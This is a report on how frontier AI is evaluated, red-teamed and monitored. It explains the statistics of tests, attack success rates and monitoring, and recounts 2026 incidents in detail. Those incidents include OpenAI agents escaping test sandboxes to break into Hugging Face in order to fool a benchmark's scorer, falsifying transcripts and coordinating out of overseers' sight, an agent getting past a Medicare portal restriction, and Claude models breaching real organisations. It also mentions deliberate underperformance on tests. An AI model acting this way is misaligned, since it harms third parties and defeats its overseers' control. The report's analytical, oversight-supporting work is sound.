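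One explanation for the weak laboratory result is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill people learn by watching and doing. Participants in both groups of Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation. They reviewed the participants' conversations in November 2026 and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

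How long the trial remains reassuring depends on which explanation is right. If bad advice held the novices back, that obstacle will shrink as models improve, but a lack of manual skill may persist. The reanalysis assessed only the advice, not what people would have done with it, so it cannot show that the novices would now succeed. As of early December 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have used that year's models, so the best evidence on physical work comes from models more than a year old.

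Laboratory success is also a long way from an attack. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that an attacker would also have to obtain materials, turn the agent into a weapon and release it, and that nobody has a good way to test the whole route. Evaluators rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) introduces a review of how far these tests are from estimating real-world risk.

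Researchers rely on expert judgement to estimate real-world risk from trial results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters put the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak twice as high if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. Such forecasts are uncertain. In a survey linked to Hong's trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted core success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, far above the 5.2% and 6.6% that the trial found.

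### What a success or a failure proves

If a model finds an unknown flaw in a hardened browser, the result shows that it can do so, at least under the test conditions. Failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability or have deliberately underperformed, or the testers may have used the wrong harness, set a broken task or stopped after too few attempts.

An illustrative calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose experts think a model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or to lack it. The test detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present, and 2% of the time a model without it passes anyway. After a success, the probability that the model has the ability rises from 50% to 97%. After a failure, it is:

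(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.29

A model that fails the test therefore still has a 29% chance of having the dangerous ability. If better elicitation raises the detection rate to 95%, that chance after a failure falls to about 5%. Successes can be weak evidence too. If leaked answers or shortcuts let 30% of models without the ability pass, a success at the original detection rate raises the probability that a model has the ability to only 67%.

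A developer that wants to show that a model is below a threshold should therefore provide evidence of the test's detection rate as well as the model's score. Taylor and colleagues' game is one of the few attempts to measure something like this rate, which was possible because the organisers knew which models had hidden abilities. A regulator could require a similar exercise in which evaluators try to find an ability planted in a test model.

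### Early warnings from imperfect tests

Defenders of evaluations reply that even imperfect tests have prompted precautions in time. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply a stricter safety level to the model. Earlier studies of this type often had only 8 to 10 participants, far too few for a precise estimate.

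Hong's trial, which included Opus 4, is limited evidence that this was a false alarm, because it left out acquisition, which Anthropic had tested along with planning. The precaution was also reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

Astra's cyber tests are a stronger case. OpenAI suspected that the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench because the answers had leaked, so it ran more tests, which revealed abilities that memorization couldn't explain. The benchmark was flawed but still useful because OpenAI treated the high score as a reason to investigate.

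Developers can also fail to act on a warning. METR published its findings on Sol's cheating on 26 June 2026, including incidents in which the model had tried to get around restrictions. The Hugging Face break-in happened the following month. METR had not predicted the break-in, but it had described a model exploiting its test environment, and OpenAI still ran the cyber test without working monitoring.

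These cases support using a high score to trigger precautions. They give much less support to using a low score to clear a model, because in all of them a test detected something. A dangerous ability that every test missed would not appear among them until somebody used it, so nobody can calculate from them how often evaluations fail.

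## Red-teaming and what its results show

A capability evaluation estimates how often a model succeeds at set tasks, whereas red-teamers look for failures and decide what to try next based on their latest results. A single reproducible failure proves that a safeguard can fail, no matter how many attempts it took. The share of attempts that worked is less informative because it depends on how the red-teamers spent their time.

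In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace the term "red-teaming" to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team modelled how the Soviet Union would behave. AI red teams often target a whole product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes Microsoft's practice as imitating real attacks on complete systems, not just testing the model.

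### How an exercise works

The invented model Kestrel can serve as an example again. Its filters lasted six hours at first and nine days after repairs. All figures are illustrative.

The developer and the red team first agree which version of the product to attack and which outcomes count as failures. For Kestrel, a failure is working code that exploits a flaw in any of ten listed programs. A looser goal such as "harmful output" causes arguments later. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare attacks. Ten of them concerned political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one of the ten; seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

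Next they define the attacker. Kestrel's attacker is an experienced criminal programmer with a paid account and no access to the weights. The team gets four people for ten working days and $20,000 of model usage. Feffer and colleagues suggest asking whether such resources realistically match the adversary's. A team's resources seldom can, since a criminal may have months. To compensate, a developer may tell the team how the filters work.

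During the exercise, the team logs every attempt, including the failures, with the time spent and the versions of the model and filters. If it kept only the successes, nobody could tell whether a safeguard had withstood an attack or had never been tested.

The team then rates each failure by what an attacker would gain from it. AISI warns that a model's compliance with a forbidden request may not indicate the risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Kestrel's red team therefore runs the code, and rates a failure as serious if the code works, the attack succeeds in at least half of repeated attempts, and the same attack works for several of the ten programs.

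Kestrel's developer retrains the filter on many variations of the wording the team used, because blocking only the exact wording would take an afternoon but stop almost nobody. It also checks that customers with ordinary security questions still get answers. A second team then repeats the old attacks to confirm the repair and searches for new ones. It finds a new attack that works on the ninth day of ten, so a team with one week would have reported that the repaired filters held.

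### Who does the attacking

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, on models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Two of the developers reported six to seven months of red-teaming before release. Members of the public and paid online workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and concentrated on harms that were quick to produce.

| Attackers | What they cover well | What they tend to miss |
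|---|---|---|
| Expert team | Difficult failures in fields its members know, and whether an answer is really dangerous | Other fields and languages |
| Public competition | Many different ideas in a short time | Slow attacks, and subjects too sensitive to open to the public |
| Bounty (payment for each reported failure) | New attacks for as long as the scheme runs | Failures worth more to a criminal than the payment |
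| Automated attacker | Very many variations, repeated cheaply after each change | Failures that its scoring program does not recognise |

Open recruitment is most useful where the failure depends on language or culture. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 exercise by the US standards agency NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence that any US resident could join. It also describes a Singaporean exercise that looked for bias in nine countries and languages, which a small team of specialists in one city could hardly have covered. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, joined the security company Gray Swan and British partners.

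A bounty is cheap, but a month without reports is hard to interpret. The safeguards may be strong, or the payment may be too low to attract skilled testers. The operator of a competition at least knows how many people tried to break the safeguards.

Researchers first automated red-teaming to find more failures than they could with handwritten tests. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) had one model write test questions for another and used a classifier to pick out the bad answers. It found tens of thousands of failures, but the method isn't guaranteed to find all the critical ones. For example, a classifier that recognises insults will miss a subtly dangerous chemistry answer. A high count can also mislead, since 10,000 successful attacks may all exploit the same flaw. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*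 (2025) therefore counts unique, validated vulnerabilities per unit of time, and reports how many kinds of threat they cover and how often each can be reproduced.

No published study appears to have measured how often separate red teams find the same failures in a frontier model. The closest evidence suggests that teams overlap on the failures that are easy to find. *STAR* (2024) notes that people given an open brief tend to look for familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially if the rewards favour obvious harms. More attacks may therefore produce more duplicates and still leave whole areas untested.

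Measuring the overlap would give a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. Suppose one team finds 20 failures and another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's failures, which suggests that its 15 are about half of all the failures. The total would then be about 30, of which the teams have found 25 and missed about 5. The method assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. If both teams mostly found the easy ones, the true total is higher, so 30 is better treated as a minimum.

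### Success rates, hours and repairs

The usual measure is the attack success rate, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading. It is normally the share of attack *goals* that the attackers achieved, whether they had one try at each goal or several hundred.

Suppose model A gives way on 10% of tries and model B on 2%. A's red team tries each forbidden request once and reports a success rate of 10%. B's red team tries each request 50 times and counts a success if any try works. If the tries are independent, its expected rate is:

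1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

B is five times harder to break on any one try, but its reported attack success rate is more than six times as high as A's. With 50 tries per request, A's rate would have been over 99%.

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for a rival attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% figure came from the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% figure from a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also took the plain requests from a study by Chu and colleagues and repeated them 50 times on a smaller Llama 2 model, with no attack method, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in Chu and colleagues' study had scored 88%. The two studies scored answers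 differently, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but much of the attacks' apparent power may have come from repeated tries.

The program that scores the answers can also distort a comparison. For example, two systems might each fail on half of the requests, and the scoring program might be right 80% of the time on both. If it recognises 90% of the first system's failures but also flags 30% of its safe answers, the reported failure rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. If it recognises 76% of the second system's failures and flags 16% of its safe answers, the reported rate is 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that red teams report the scoring program's errors separately for each system, but few do.

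The number of expert hours needed to find the first serious failure is a better measure for a regulator, because it comes close to measuring how slow and expensive a safeguard makes misuse, which is the safeguard's purpose. The result depends heavily on who the experts are. If they find no serious failure in 320 hours, the result should be recorded as "more than 320 hours", because "none found" doesn't show how long they searched.

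The share of failures repaired shows whether the developer acted on the results. It should be reported with severity ratings, since a developer that repairs 18 of 20 failures may have left the worst two. A repair should count only after a retest.

### What a clean result is worth

A red-team test that finds no failures can be good evidence against a type of failure that would be common. Kaur (2026) calculates the strength of this evidence for a fixed list of prompts in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If 520 independent prompts produce no failure, the true failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. But a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass the same test 59% of the time.

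Real prompt lists provide less information than their length suggests because many prompts are variations on the same few templates. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and the answers within a group are only slightly correlated (0.1), 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

When a person is searching for failures, each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A team that sends 5,000 prompts in two weeks and finds no failures counts as one unsuccessful attempt. From that count alone, an equally skilled team starting afresh could still have up to a 95% chance of succeeding. If three teams fail independently, the upper limit falls to 63%.

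The count doesn't reflect the team's skill. Suppose a team defeats 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones, and a regulator thinks a product's safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong. After one failed campaign, the probability that they are weak drops to 10%. If the team also defeats 85% of strong safeguards, the same failure only lowers the probability to 40%, because the team was likely to succeed either way and its failure was probably due to chance. A team's high success rate on other products therefore doesn't guarantee that its failure is good evidence of strong safeguards.

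Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models that could reveal a red team's detection rate, but almost never report the results. The rate on strong safeguards is harder to establish because someone must first know that the safeguards are strong. Both rates will remain rough estimates, but without them, a red team's finding no problems shows little more than how long it tried.

### How long safeguards hold

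AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, gives the clearest figures on how much effort a jailbreak takes. AISI's experts tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many forbidden requests, in this case about the misuse of biology. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, where a publicly known weakness was enough, and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long, where they had to develop a new attack. A red team given six hours might well have passed the later system.

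Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and biology is among the best-defended subjects. AISI found that other subjects were often much easier to attack in the same model, and that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some very recent systems from other companies. Safeguards on models with published weights failed far faster than those on well-defended closed models. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

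The safeguards still have some value. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to break them, and most people who might misuse a model are not experts in attacking one. AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widespread. This argument depends on the delay being long enough to matter, and a well-funded group can easily pay for seven hours of an expert's time.

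Public competitions have produced much larger numbers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long competition against AI agents built on 22 frontier models. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The paper also reports results by forbidden behaviour. With a single query, models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten queries the figure was close to 100% for most models. Both the 3.4% and the ten-query figure are accurate, but the ten-query figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can try ten times.

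The attacks also worked on two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, that had not been in the competition. AISI compared the models' resistance to the competition's attacks with their scores on a standard science test, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Developers therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

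In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attacker that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This complicates the use of expert hours as a measure, because if a program can do much of the searching, the hours may fall even though the safeguards are as strong as before. A figure from 2025 and one from 2027 would be comparable only if both teams had the same tools. In October 2026, AISI also tested a different safeguard for openly released protein models, which was to filter dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it.

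### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued in 2024 that when officials and companies presented red-teaming as an answer to every risk, it came close to security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them much. President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times, but its definition of the term did not settle who should do the testing, with what resources, or what should happen afterwards.

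Their evidence was how much the activities called red-teaming varied. The six exercises differed in what developers looked for, who did the testing and how long it lasted. Only half published examples of the harmful behaviour. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers, of which 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone would reject, such as leaking private data.

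The six cases were not a representative sample, and the companies may have done more than they disclosed. Feffer and colleagues also acknowledged that in every case red-teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They objected to treating such an unstructured activity as proof of safety, and that objection still applies to any law that requires red-teaming without specifying what it involves.

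Standards bodies have started to define AI red-teaming. ISO/IEC, the joint international standards effort, is preparing a technical specification, TS 42119-7, that covers terminology, the choice of objectives, and methods for planning and carrying out an exercise. Work began in April 2025, and the German standards body DIN lists it as a work item without a publication date (*ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*). ISO/IEC also has a working-group draft of a companion specification on generative AI, which covers red-teaming too. Both specifications are guidance, and their published summaries don't include a minimum level of effort.

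Governments have moved a little faster. AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025, and in September it published an approach, borrowed from cybersecurity, for reporting ways to bypass them. In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice guidance, which covers evaluation more generally. Yet in October AISI was still setting out which technical practices developers most urgently needed and how it would help develop those practices.

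Disclosure has improved least. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the number of failures and the number of attempts. Even exact numbers can be inadequate, as Anthropic's document for Claude 2, an older model, shows. It reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times, and the document omitted the number of bad answers, which users needed because they receive individual answers. Release decisions have changed since the six cases, as OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, though not because of any published red-team result.

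*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes AI red teams for looking mostly for technical flaws in models, when red-teaming began as a way to question a whole plan. Better reporting would not fix this. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident supports the criticism, since a team that only attacked the model's refusals would not have noticed the missing monitoring.

### What a regulator could specify

The EU already requires adversarial testing of the most powerful models. Such a requirement needs to be detailed enough that a company cannot meet it with a few hours of testing, but it also needs to leave testers free to choose their methods.

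The regulator could start by defining an attacker profile for each serious threat. For biological weapons, this might cover both a novice with an ordinary account and a trained biologist with help from someone skilled at defeating filters. Each profile should state the tools allowed, including automated attackers, and the regulator should update it as those tools improve.

A minimum for red-teaming effort would specify expert hours and the number of separate campaigns. An illustrative rule might require 300 hours from each of two teams that do not share notes. The overlap between their findings would show roughly how much remains undiscovered. Longer lists of prompts are a poor substitute where failures are rare. Kaur considers a regulator who starts undecided and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To accept a test with no failures as evidence that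 a model fails on 0.5% of prompts rather than 1%, this regulator would need about 900 prompts. If both rates were a hundred times lower, it would need about 92,000. Teams may stop once they reach any minimum, so they should also report how close they were to a failure when time ran out.

At least one red team should be independent of the developer. Feffer and colleagues observe that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an outside team may recommend it but has no power to enforce it. An outside team would have some of that power if it reported to the regulator and the company at the same time. The regulator could also require the team to show first that it can find problems in a deliberately weakened model, which would expose a team chosen for being easy to satisfy.

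Developers have a good reason to keep successful attacks secret, but that reason does not apply to the hours spent testing, the cost, the number of attempts and failures, the severity ratings or the areas nobody tested. They could publish these details and give the attacks to the regulator in confidence. Since attacks often transfer between models, the regulator would also need a way to warn other developers.

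Developers should have to retest after each serious repair and whenever they change the model, the filters or the tools connected to them. Repeating old attacks takes little enough effort to do every time, and larger changes would call for a search for new ones. For a model with published weights, the developer has to finish this work before release.

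## Monitoring during testing, internal use and release

Developers rely on monitoring to notice when a model is due for a retest. Monitoring covers how customers use a released model and how the model behaves during training, testing and the developer's own daily work. The best-known incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, which many developers had been monitoring less closely.

### What developers watch

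During training, developers test a model's capabilities at intervals and examine how it carries out tasks, since a model that learns to cheat in training may also cheat elsewhere. Counting all incidents together can hide a rise in serious ones. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. Agents in that run had communicated without permission at a fairly constant rate, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

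Inside the company, staff use models as agents to write code and run experiments. A monitor, often another AI model, checks the agents' commands, the accounts and network connections they use, and their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking whether a monitor covers the activity that matters, whether it reliably flags harmful behaviour, and whether people escalate and review the flags properly.

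After release, developers also watch customers' requests, the model's answers, patterns across accounts, and reports of misuse or new ways around the safeguards. Some monitors only raise an alarm, while others can stop an action before it happens. In OpenAI's coding product, Codex, customers can have a second model review any action that needs special permission. The second model either blocks risky actions or asks the user to confirm them.

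### Risk indicators and control indicators

A risk indicator measures whether the danger has risen, for example by counting how many simulated networks a model can take over. A control indicator measures whether the safeguards still work, for example by recording how long a red team needs to defeat the filters. Stelling and colleagues describe the two as an if-then pair, in which the control indicator must reach a set level if the risk indicator reaches its own. If the developer can't achieve that, it should pause development or release until it can.

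Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the invented model used earlier, decides that a model completing at least 20 of its 40 hacking exercises needs filters that withstand a red team for at least five days. Kestrel completes 22 and the filters last nine days, so the developer may release it. Three months later, somebody publishes a tool that defeats the filters in four hours. A developer that tracked only capability would miss this change, because Kestrel still completes 22 exercises. But the control indicator has fallen below its five-day minimum, so the developer has to act.

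The number of alerts alone is a poor indicator of either kind. A rise may mean models are behaving worse or the monitor has improved, and a fall may mean the monitor has stopped working. Better control indicators include the share of agent runs that a monitor covers, the share of deliberately planted misbehaviour it catches, and the time between an alert and a pause. Outsiders can test these too. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

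### From a signal to a report

Monitoring works as a loop. When a signal meets the trigger for review, someone reviews it, then the developer acts and reports what happened to the people who need to know. The action may change the model or its safeguards, which then need monitoring again.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such a loop for the company's own agents, with signals from monitors that read the agents' chain of thought and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class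 models, it also requires the monitoring for all other tool use.

This rule has the advantage that uncertainty leads to a pause, but an hour may pass between detection and a decision. That would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face break-in, which took days, but an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. A monitor therefore has to be able to block actions that are quick and hard to undo.

Some signals should also trigger a new evaluation. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to update their risk assessment when they have reasonable grounds to think their earlier case for a model's safety no longer holds. Its examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents or near misses, and developments that undermine earlier tests. For the most capable models, it requires an update at least every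 six months, even without such a trigger.

Most of these triggers have examples from 2026, including the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, the two settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle score without new training, and the audits that undermined earlier coding results. But "reasonable grounds" leaves the developer a lot of discretion. A stricter trigger would specify the event. For example, any escape from a test environment would stop similar tests until someone had explained the escape.

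### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, one in a million of which is dangerous. Suppose also that its monitor detects 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

Dangerous conversations: 100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100

True flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False flags: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of conversations correctly. Reviewing each flag for ten minutes would take nearly 17,000 hours. If the service handles that many conversations in a day, it would need about 2,100 full-time reviewers. Automatically blocking every flagged account would cut off about 1,000 innocent customers for each dangerous one.

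This is called the base-rate problem because the result depends heavily on how rare the danger is. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five true flags. To make half of the flags real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a thousandfold.

A second review stage is usually more practical. The first monitor has to use little compute per conversation because it reads everything, but the second can be slower and more careful because it reads only what the first flagged. Suppose the second monitor flags 90% of the dangerous conversations it reads and clears 99% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 86 true flags and 1,000 false ones, so about one in 13 is real. People can review them all in about 180 hours, but the service now misses about 14 dangerous conversations instead of 5.

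The second stage may clear fewer false alarms than that, because the harmless conversations that reach it are the ones that look most dangerous. Hugging Face's staff ran into this problem in July when they sent records of the attack to commercial frontier models for analysis. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish the defenders from an attacker. If the second stage clears only 80% of the harmless conversations, 20,000 false flags remain.

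The second stage therefore helps more if it uses different evidence, such as the customer's identity or the account's history. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts its security signals, and the company credits the detection to a combination of several signals.

False flags are much easier to handle when developers monitor their own dangerous tests. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six runs involved in incidents among the 141,006 evaluation runs it reviewed. A monitor with the error rates above would have produced about six true flags and 141 false ones. A small team could read those, although agent transcripts can be very long. But a billion runs would produce about a million false flags, so developers need to decide which work is dangerous enough for the closest review.

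Monitoring also depends on accurate records of what the model did. METR found that agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about reports that changes had made GPT-6 Astra harder to audit than the company's earlier models. Developers should therefore keep separate records of network traffic and account activity that the monitored agent cannot alter.

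### Copies that nobody can watch

A developer can monitor customers only while their requests pass through systems it controls. If it publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer can't see their requests, suspend them or make them install a better filter. A company that hosts the model for others can monitor its own customers, but those who object can switch to another host or run the model themselves.

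Hugging Face's investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, after the commercial models refused to help. They ran it on their own servers, which kept the attack records and stolen credentials inside the company, so GLM-5.2's developer saw none of the work. The developer also would not see what a criminal did with the model on their own servers.

The developer of an open-weight model can still follow published research, incident reports and modified versions that people share. It can also retest its own copy when a new tool appears. It may learn this way that the danger has increased, but it can no longer do much about the copies already in circulation. The victim of an attack may not learn which kind of model was used. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it didn't know whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. The agents behind the attack belonged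 to a developer that was testing its own models.

### The July break-in

The trouble at OpenAI began on 8 May, two months before the break-in. During training, an agent received a task that depended on files it could not access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through a shared service that supplied agents with software. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

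By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, which was forbidden. An OpenAI team noticed this and the message board around that time, but the managers who later handled the incident didn't learn what these findings meant.

On 26 June agents in a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym took control of the shared service. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert the next day, and staff correctly traced the activity to the evaluation and the message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI investigated on 5 July, found that the agents had gained administrator access, and took the service offline. It repaired the flaws it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

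Agents built a new message board and regained internet access on 8 July. They were trying to pass ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198, some of which may have been impossible. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which they thought might hold useful material. They gained control of some of its servers and downloaded private code.

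Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity in its systems. On 20 July it found that its agents held credentials Hugging Face had already replaced, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

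OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research colleague wrote the METR report after six days on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part.

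OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. But OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognise such behaviour, so the same incident is an easy test for them. A page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI had three warnings before 11 July: its own team's observation in May and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) drew the same conclusion from the technical report. The failure was mostly in reviewing warnings and acting on them, which a better detector would not have fixed.

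The outside investigation couldn't examine that failure, because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside its scope. It also left out the earlier training incidents. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective then found one that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. They reconstructed about 17,000 posts that agents had left on a nearly abandoned German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the posts stopped abruptly after the site received visits linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had noticed and shut the agents down. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

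### Three more incidents

The other incidents varied in how long they went unnoticed.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester noticed | Who heard, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, 9 days after the break-in began | Hugging Face on 20 July; the public on 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | The agency on 10 September; the public on 24 September |
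| Anthropic's evaluations | Earliest case in April | After 21 July, about three months after the earliest case | The public on 30 July |
| AISI's evaluation | Began 25 July | 28 July, at most 3 days later | OpenAI on 3 August; the public by 4 August |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. When the website of Australia's public health insurance programme blocked access to some information, the agent found a way around the restriction. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI reported that the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

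The delays were more serious. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, places the intrusion at around four to five in the morning, so OpenAI's later one-hour rule might not have stopped it. OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI notified the agency responsible 29 days later, through an inbox for tips from the public. The agency's staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office took nine days to hear of it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation would also examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the intrusion.

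After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched its old cyber evaluations for incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, had been given a fictional hacking exercise that should have been sealed off, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. PBS reports that the models used only basic techniques. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) adds that two of the organisations hadn't noticed the breaches.

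AISI deliberately gave the agents in its evaluation internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. OpenAI (2026) explains that AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. AISI counted 19 events that went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

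AISI did best, probably because it monitored network traffic during the test and its staff acted at once. The cases also show that developers cannot rely on victims to raise the alarm. At most two of the five organisations broken into in the first three cases had noticed on their own.

### Isolating a test

After the break-in, OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and agent program could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. Capability tests have to omit these safeguards, so the protection must come from the test environment.

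An agent can escape its sandbox, the isolated computer in which it works, through a flaw in a service the sandbox can reach. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but the software service they shared did. OpenAI now places high-risk work behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw shouldn't let an agent escape. It is also building automated tests that try to break out of the sandbox. Such a test before each run might have revealed Anthropic's misconfiguration.

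Fictional targets need checking too. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, told a model to attack an invented organisation whose name happened to match a real web address. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the model broke into the real website. Checking either the name or the connection would have prevented this.

Complete isolation can lower a model's score, so AISI had a good reason to allow internet access. A compromise is to offer only stored copies of approved pages and tools. In May, some agents used OpenAI's controlled route to the internet to write to outside websites, so a route meant for reading has to block writing.

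Testers should also remove impossible tasks or reward the model for reporting them, since agents with no legitimate way to succeed were central to OpenAI's incident. Someone with the authority to stop the test has to watch it while it runs. A regulator that requires dangerous-capability tests could ask for evidence of all these precautions before the test begins.

### How soon a developer must report

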